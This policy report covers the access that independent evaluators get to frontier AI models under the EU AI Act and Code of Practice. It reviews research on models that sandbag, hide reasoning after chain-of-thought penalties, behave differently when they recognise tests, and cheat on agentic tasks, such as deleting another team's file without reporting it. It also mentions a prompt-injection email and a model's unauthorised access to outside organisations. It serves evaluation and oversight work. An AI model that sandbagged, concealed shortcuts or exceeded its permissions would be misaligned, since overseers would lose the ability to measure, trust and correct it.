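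The European Commission recognises that general-purpose models are getting better at biology and that someone could misuse them in ways that threaten public health. But it raises this in the plan's section on evaluation, so the university's best prospect is the 2027 capacity, if the Commission's call allows universities to take part.

Even the group measuring hacking ability might get less than it needs under the Blueprint. The Commission does not mention helpful-only versions of models, raw chain of thought, a minimum period of access or the right to publish unfavourable findings. Evaluators often need these, although defenders can do without most of them.

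The group might also get the model too late to influence its release. The Commission wants outside testing before release, but plans to arrange this through the AI Office and specialised evaluators, under the AI Act. Technology companies dispute whether the Act's rules apply before a model goes on the market, Bertuzzi reports, and the leading developers have so far preferred to work with the UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to regulate them.

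## What access does EU law already give independent evaluators?

The Blueprint will add no duties for developers, but the AI Act already imposes some that affect outside testing. Independent evaluators can get access to a model if its developer brings them in, as the EU's Code of Practice expects for the most advanced models, or if the European Commission appoints them to test it on the Commission's behalf. The Act gives other evaluators no right to access.

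### What developers owe before release

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, and the Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing. A developer could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

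The Code of Practice goes further in its rules on testing, which are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted the chapter as one way to comply with Article 55. A company that signs the Code agrees to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model covered by Article 55 before it goes on the EU market, in addition to the company's own tests.

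Appendix 3.5 entitles these evaluators to "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4 gives an idea of what "adequate" means:

- access, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, raw outputs, chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
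- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
- enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that would lower a score artificially

The first item alone ranges from AL1 to AL3 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, and the words "as appropriate" let the developer judge how much of it a given test needs. Appendix 3.2 narrows that discretion by requiring testers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". If a plausible attacker could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, an evaluator who can only send prompts does not meet this standard. Appendix 3.3 also requires tests of the safeguards under attack.

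The developer may weigh all this against security. For example, it can run background checks on anyone who might be able to read or change unreleased weights.

The Code's guidance on testing time is that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1. This doesn't prove that Anthropic, which has signed the Code, broke it, because the 20 days are only an example and the Code exempts some updates from outside testing altogether.

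### When developers can skip outside testing

A developer needs no outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous.

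The exemption seems sensible for trivial updates, since it avoids repeating a month of tests. It works less well for dangers that benchmarks miss. A new model might score the same as its predecessor but deceive users more often, and the developer may not know until someone tests for it.

Small changes can also add up. If a developer treats a two-point gain on a hacking benchmark as minor, and each update serves as the reference for the next, five updates could add ten points without any outside test. The developer would have to find no material increase in risk each time and justify that finding to the AI Office, but nothing in the Code clearly rules this out.

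The other exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, and the Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, separate from the 20 days of testing. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. As worded, the exemption could also cover a search that fails because evaluators reject the developer's terms.

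The AI Office can check some of this. Before release, a signatory sends it a report describing the access outside evaluators had and how their findings affected the decision to go ahead. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public may never see these details.

### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories agree to provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to models already on the market. The access covers the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both where it exists. Developers can provide it through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies to this measure, and the measure does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

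Developers must publish their criteria for assessing applications, which is the closest the Code comes to letting evaluators apply on their own initiative. But the developer writes the criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough. It may also set stricter criteria for the version with few safeguards, which is often the version evaluators need most.

Evaluators who get access have better terms than many private contracts offer. The developer may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on their inputs or outputs without permission. It also promises no "legal or technical retaliation" for their testing or publications. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, mishandle users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication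 by at most 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only evaluators the developer has accepted, not researchers who test in secret.

### The argument over compulsory testing

All these promises apply only to companies that sign the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined in 2025. Non-signatories must still comply with Article 55, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may do so by other appropriate methods. A non-signatory could rely on thorough internal tests, and the AI Office would have to decide whether those were good enough.

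Industry representatives opposed compulsory external testing while the experts were drafting the Code. They argued in part that, because the Act allows internal or external testing, a code that explains the Act should leave the choice to the company.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the European technology policy think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code follows this closely, with a search period of 20 business days (four weeks), but it also exempts similarly safe models. Soder and Oueslati point out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes, boilers and the largest online platforms. The comparison supports having an independent assessor, but AI evaluators know much less about what makes a model safe than boiler inspectors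 know about boilers.

Soder and Oueslati argue that an assessment is cheap for a company that spends millions or billions on training. Without one, small European firms that build products on the model would have to check it themselves, though they lack the bargaining power to demand information from the developer. They seem right about the direct cost, since even the API credits that METR used at OpenAI would be a small expense for a leading developer.

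Delay is a more serious objection. A four-week search for evaluators followed by four weeks of testing takes eight weeks, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Developers can avoid much of this delay by choosing evaluators while the model is still being trained, but some delay will remain because evaluators need time with a near-final version.

Developers also worry about keeping their information secret. The Code lets them require evaluators to protect commercially confidential information and to have suitable security. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to go further and accredit evaluators, so that companies would feel safer sharing information with them.

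### When the Commission tests a model

The Commission doesn't need a developer's consent to access a model. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the board that represents the member states. It can do so if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and can request access through APIs or other "appropriate technical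 means and tools, including source code".

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

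Article 92 leaves room for argument about which technical means are "appropriate". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* settles much of this. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August. Besides APIs and source code, the Commission may request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and for more than that. On paper this goes beyond AL3, which does not require access to the weights.

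The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which would prevent a developer from granting access through an interface too slow to be useful. It may require the developer to turn off logging so that the company can't see what the testers are looking for. Turning off logging also makes it harder for the company to notice theft, and the Commission may require it only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

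These provisions changed little during the consultation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes almost the same list of access in the spring draft. Developers did get more time to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, at least 21 days, up from 14.

### The experts the Commission can appoint

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a difficulty because evaluators usually gain experience with closed models by signing contracts with developers. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, would count against it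 but would not automatically exclude it, since the Commission only has to consider such ties.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gives the view of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute supported the draft's broad access and the power to turn off logging, but wanted stricter rules on independence after a transition. It proposed that experts could come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few qualified people work elsewhere. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for a developer.

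The Commission adopted parts of this. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss them if serious doubts arise about their independence. It did not adopt the waiting period or the two-stage rule.

Uuk also recommended that evaluations last long enough for the complexity and risk of the model, that the Commission publish summaries of the results, and that it be explicitly given access to versions without safeguards. The final text includes none of this. The omission of access to versions without safeguards may matter little, because a developer's employees usually have such versions and the Commission can ask for whatever employees have. The lack of a provision on publication matters more, because appointed experts must keep confidential information secret and the regulation gives them no right to publish what they find. An evaluator who discovers a serious problem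 with a model may have to let the Commission decide whether to tell the public.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission also wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators. The AI Office could use the answers to check whether companies are keeping the promises they made under the Code. The Commission has not published the answers.

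Cornelißen reports that the first requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests too. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, these requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

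As of early December, no such evaluation or fine appears to have become public. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

The companies may contest how far these powers reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Companies can also argue that the rules do not apply before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), however, describes the powers as allowing evaluation before release. If the companies' reading prevailed, experts appointed by the Commission might be unable to test a model until customers were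 already using it.

Staffing also limits what the Commission can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The Commission will therefore probably depend on outside experts for much of its testing, unless the planned EU evaluation capacity takes on some of it.

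### What an evaluator still cannot demand

The university group studying biological risk has only a weak case for access under the Blueprint. Under the Code, it can offer to test a new model before release or apply for access afterwards under Measure 3.5, but the developer can refuse in both cases, and the Code gives the group no appeal. The group could also apply to become one of the Commission's experts, but then the Commission would decide whether to test the model, and for what.

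| | Outside testing before release | Outside testing after release | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Code, Appendix 3.5 | Code, Measure 3.5 | AI Act, Article 92 |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer, using published criteria | Commission |
| Deepest access named | Activations and gradients | Version with fewest safeguards; chain of thought | Weights; everything employees have |
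| Time | 20 business days or more for most tests | No minimum | No minimum |
| Publication | Depends on the contract | Developer can normally delay it by 30 business days at most | No duty to publish |
| If the developer refuses | AI Office can examine whether it meets Article 55 in another way | AI Office can examine whether it meets Article 55 in another way | Fine |

The group can still press its case indirectly. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. The group could also take evidence to the scientific panel, whose alert can prompt an evaluation. But it would need evidence first, which is hard to get without access.

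The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply through a national regulator for data from the largest online platforms, which must normally provide it. The AI Act has no equivalent for models. One reason for caution about adding one is that a model without safeguards can do more damage if misused than most platform data.

Current proposals would strengthen the Commission's position more than that of independent evaluators. The AI Office is seeking expert advice on "embedded evaluations" (European Commission, *Call for participants*), and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) supports access but argues that it is only a first step, because developers would still decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that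 would make these choices visible without prescribing them.

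## Does deeper access change what evaluators find?

The EU's Code of Practice provides for "adequate" access for outside evaluators, but it mentions activations and gradients only in a passage about developers' own testing teams. A developer can therefore say that a particular outside test doesn't need them. Experiments since 2024 give some idea of when a test does need them. Evaluators who can retrain a model often uncover knowledge that prompting misses. Reading a model's internals has helped less reliably. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models that researchers deliberately altered.

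### The argument against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only query a model can show that it has a problem but can rarely rule one out. A model accepts too many inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss failures that only an unusual prompt sets off.

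They also complained that an auditor who sees only the final output can't study the model separately from its filters, and that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. They saw little value in asking the model to explain itself, because language models often give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer.

They think deeper access would help in several ways. Gradients speed up the search for inputs that make the model fail, and fine-tuning can bring out dangerous knowledge that safety training has only hidden. Internals may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't pander. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations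 whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have a better reason to trust the chatbot. The example is a little optimistic, since a better classifier might still succeed.

Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier research and did not run their own comparison of auditors with different levels of access. Some of their strongest evidence that access to gradients helps came from image recognition, and they acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text.

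*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A model that an auditor has retrained or steered differs somewhat from the one customers will use. The two papers are compatible, since neither rules out deeper access or dismisses queries, but they don't establish which tests need deeper access.

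### Recovering knowledge that a model seemed to have lost

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight *unlearning* methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. These methods try to remove a chosen area of knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved copies at eight stages of each method, which gave them 64 models, and added one that another team had published.

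They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the most successful unlearning method had removed the targeted knowledge from Llama. The model originally answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

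Fine-tuning was also quick, taking at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Against six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. One method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but it left a model that could barely write fluent text.

The comparison between prompt attacks and fine-tuning is imperfect. Some of the prompt attacks used gradients to design the prompts, so they were stronger than anything a black-box tester could build from the model's answers alone. This makes the fine-tuning result more impressive. But in some cases the fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers, so the training may have taught the model a little as well as uncovering what it already knew, although 128 examples are not much to learn from.

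The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, a slightly weaker but still strong result.

A customer who can only prompt a model cannot fine-tune it, so the 66% overstates what that customer could extract today. Che and colleagues see the figure as a cautious estimate that allows for prompt attacks nobody has invented yet. Tampering results also modestly improved their predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would do, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and tests into one toolkit, which should make such work easier to repeat on other models.

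### Prompting sometimes beats fine-tuning

A model could also look weak because it is sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) studied this using models trained to show a skill only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers had the password, they knew what the model could do and could measure how much of it other methods recovered. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered everything. The researchers warned that fine-tuning may fail if nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than people are.

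Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), building password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose training disrupts the internal representations that the skill depends on. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues later tested both kinds in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), along with four open models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, that they had only prompted to answer wrongly.

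The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the better of two prompting methods, and after the best standard fine-tuning the team tried. One prompting method gave the model five worked examples, and the other started its answer for it.

| Model | How it hid its ability | Best prompting | Best fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Prompted to fail | 31% | 68% |
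| Qwen3-32B | Prompted to fail | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompted to fail | 51% | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted to fail | 28% | 74% |
| Mistral, base version | Password-locked | 58% | 39% |
| Mistral, instruct version | Password-locked | 51% | 21% |
| Mistral, base version | Circuit-broken | 61% | 58% |
| Mistral, instruct version | Circuit-broken | 28% | 34% |

Fine-tuning did better on four models and prompting on the other four. Testers would have badly underestimated Llama if they had used only prompts, and the password-locked models if they had used only fine-tuning. Evaluators don't know in advance which kind of model they have, so they need to be able to try both methods. Fine-tuning was also erratic. On Qwen, full fine-tuning averaged 64% over five trials, with a spread of about 19 points either side.

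Niyigaba and colleagues then ran an experiment that requires access to the model's internals. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of *attention heads*, components that pass information between words. The team recorded which heads tended to vary together when the model answered honestly and when it sandbagged, then switched off the heads whose correlations with other heads had weakened most.

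On Llama, five worked examples alone brought the score to 20%, and switching off the selected heads as well raised it to 47%. Switching off random heads gave inconsistent results and often lowered the score, so the choice of heads seems to matter. The benefit varied a lot, and on Qwen the same treatment added only a quarter of a point to the method that writes the start of the answer.

### A blind test with five models

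In these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, but evaluators usually don't know whether a model is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a more realistic test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

A red team prepared five open models. Two of them sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team received the weights of all five and had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

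In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so Cedar's mistakes looked natural.

The probes had picked out Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, so the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result. Because the team had probes, black-box testing does not fully explain its failure. The failure suggests that access to activations is of limited use to evaluators who can't tell true positives from false ones.

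In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. It trained four of the five, each on one correct demonstration of a task, and looked for a jump in the score. The training recovered all of Cedar's hidden ability, and the team correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one honest model, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on Oak. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five, still worse than chance.

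Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because it sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. This is a serious problem for an evaluator checking whether a model is deceptive, but less so for one measuring how dangerous it could be, since any real gain in score is relevant to that measurement. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training before measuring capability, without waiting for reliable ways to detect sandbagging.

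Taylor's team succeeded with one demonstration, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues got low scores from fine-tuning password-locked Mistral models. The two teams used different models and training methods, and Taylor's team trained on its single example many times and kept the version that scored best. Being allowed to fine-tune a model evidently doesn't guarantee that evaluators will elicit its capabilities well.

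### What the results mean for closed models

None of these experiments used a closed frontier model. Che and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that hid its abilities in the other studies had 70 billion. The researchers had also deliberately made the models hide their abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because such a model might perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

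Fine-tuning may also be harder to use on recent models. Demonstrations written by another model can disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, and open-ended work such as research may have no correct answer to train on. But the red team trained Cedar and Oak to sandbag without having to think about it. A real sandbagger might need to reason about when to fail, and evaluators might catch it by reading its chain of thought.

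Che and colleagues found that a model can have knowledge that it does not show under any prompt the testers try. This is the finding most likely to apply to closed models, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model would be different. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Pour Demain's trial on GLM-5.1 showed that a tool for reading activations can run on a very large model, but it did not test whether evaluators with the tool find more.

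### Models that recognise a test

For closed models, the best evidence on deeper access concerns evaluation awareness. In a joint statement in May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI argued that evaluators must now assume models can always recognise a test, and that this affects every black-box result. They reported an experiment on OpenAI's o3 that gives some support for this.

Apollo tested whether editing o3's written reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. When Apollo removed passages in which o3 speculated that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API customer can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

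This is good evidence that recognising a test changed o3's behaviour. Deeper access nearly doubled the estimated rate of covert actions, but Apollo had already found them at a rate of 13.2% before removing anything. Deeper access could matter more for a model that seems to take almost no covert actions, as GPT-6 Astra did in Apollo's tests.

According to Apollo Research, Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview by examining its activations with probes and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Anthropic found signs of it at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. If those figures are right, someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed nearly nine cases in ten. But the figures depend on the tools' accuracy, and the probes in Taylor's experiment often raised false alarms.

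Anthropic ran in-house steering tests on both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and some forms of misbehaviour increased after steering. One would expect this increase if the models had been behaving better because they recognised the test. But interfering with a model's internals might also change its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so a steering test needs a comparison like the one Niyigaba and colleagues made with random heads.

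Apollo evaluates models for deception and would gain the access it is asking for. Its argument is most convincing when a test finds little or no misbehaviour, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. If a model misbehaves despite recognising the test, the evaluator has learned something important without seeing the model's internals.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

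Reading a model's chain of thought can mislead evaluators, although it seems a reasonable compromise between black-box testing and full access to internals, and some developers already allow it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

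An evaluator who looked for shortcuts only in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed many of the shortcuts the model was still taking. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was one accident at one company, but another developer could make the same mistake without noticing.

Even without access to activations, evaluators can find shortcuts that a model left out of its written reasoning, for example by comparing its actions with the task it was supposed to do. Black-box access is enough for this if they get a complete record of each run. The developer can also tell them whether any training penalised the written reasoning, which would help them decide how far to trust it without revealing anything about the weights.

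### What outsiders can find without seeing internals

Some dangerous behaviour is easy to see from the outside. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

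The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

To count this kind of cheating, a tester needs a record of what the agent did and what the task allowed. Anyone who can run the agent with the right tools can collect that. Gray Swan may have had more access to some of the models, but the test as described does not require access to activations, helpful-only versions or fine-tuning.

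Frequent cheating also doesn't take long to find. If every run carried Gemini 3.8 Flash's average risk of cheating, an evaluator would have a better than 99% chance of seeing it cheat at least once in five runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five frontier models tested by the UK AI Security Institute in July all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators would have learned much less from the models' own accounts than from checking what the models did.

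Gray Swan's results can help a company choose between agents, and the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be sampling error. The low rates are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra may cheat very little, or it may behave better when it recognises a test, and counting its actions can't show which explanation is right. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should make them harder for a model to memorise but doesn't stop it from guessing that it is being tested.

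Different tests therefore need different levels of access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) reached a similar view in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* by sorting existing methods according to the access they require. They list black-box access as enough for trying to bypass a model's safeguards and for testing it on unfamiliar kinds of data, but checking gradients for signs of a hidden backdoor requires deeper access.

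### When evaluators ran out of time

The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 lasted less than a week. This is a reason for concern, but it does not by itself show what the evaluators missed. Taylor's experiment is more informative about the effect of time, because the red team knew the right answers.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second. It ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, the only tasks where Oak sandbagged. It also did not train Yew, one of the honest models.

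The researchers later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points. They believe this would have been enough to expose Oak. However, the password itself raised the score by only 13 points, so the training exaggerated Oak's hidden ability. They also think training Yew would probably have cleared it.

With those two corrections, the blue team would have classified four of the five models correctly instead of two. Being allowed to train the models had raised that number by only one. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of extra time, since the researchers knew by then which models were sandbagging.

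More time in the first phase might not have helped much. The blue team had already tried many prompts, and some unrelated to the task improved the honest models as much as the sandbaggers, so further prompting could have produced more misleading results. Extra time would have been valuable in the second phase because the team had found a method that worked and had not finished using it.

Evaluators can save some time by preparing. Timing in Taylor's experiment began only when the blue team received the models, and the team had developed most of its methods in advance. Outside evaluators can also rehearse on open models, but they need to know beforehand what access the developer will give them. If they learn on the first morning of a five-day test that they can fine-tune the model, they may spend much of the week getting the training to work.

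## What can go wrong when outsiders get access, and what limits the damage?

Access to a model's internals can help evaluators find problems that prompting misses, but it also increases the harm a thief or careless user could do. In a May 2026 RUSI report, Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories and rate how much each kind of access increases them. They had Google's support and consulted 39 experts, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Companies disclose so few incidents that it is hard to tell these from proven threats.

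### Seven risks

- *Model theft*: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by *distillation*, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the data centres where Google trains its AI.
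- *Model manipulation*: someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor, and everyone who uses it afterwards is affected.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files.
- *Accidental exposure*: a mistake reveals the model or confidential information about it.
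- *Credential compromise*: someone steals an evaluator's password or access key.
- *Access persistence*: an account still works after the evaluation ends, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these risks rather than an eighth category.

Most of their examples don't involve model evaluation. DeepSeek, for instance, would have needed only the API that OpenAI sold to its customers. Only one, the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, involved researchers whom Meta had approved to study it. The examples show that these things can happen, but not how often they happen when evaluators have access.

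### How much each kind of access adds

The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk, not how likely an attack is. "High" means that the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" means that it helps only a little or indirectly.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
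|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High |

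Even ordinary query access is rated as a high risk for jailbreaks. But developers invite safeguard testers to find jailbreaks. The danger is that a working method reaches criminals before the developer fixes the weakness, so how testers store and report their findings matters more than how many prompts they may send.

The high rating for theft under "reading" also needs qualifying, because Hurel and colleagues put weights and activations in the same row. The danger comes mainly from the weights, since an evaluator who can read them may be able to copy the model. An evaluator who receives activations through an API never holds the weights, though the activations may reveal something about the model's design. The rating is therefore a weak reason to refuse all access to activations.

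Changing a model's internals carries the most risk overall, though much depends on which copy the evaluator changes. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that no customer uses, a backdoor in it can't reach the public unless the copy is leaked or stolen. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of isolated fine-tuning to protect against jailbreaks, but they list no controls for model manipulation. The separate copy still needs careful protection, since a model without its refusals is more dangerous if stolen.

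### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA instead of having them use it on Meta's servers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues, who cite a letter from two US senators to Meta's chief executive, classify this as accidental exposure, though someone presumably uploaded the files on purpose.

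Vetting gives weak protection once many people hold a copy. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 99% chance of keeping the model secure, the chance that all of them do is about 37% (0.99^100), so a leak is more likely than not. In Shevlane's terms, Meta had a use control, since it approved applicants, but no reproduction control to stop them from passing the model on. Meta's leak is a strong argument against handing out weights, but it provides little evidence about the risk of letting the same researchers use an API.

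### A cyber test that reached real people

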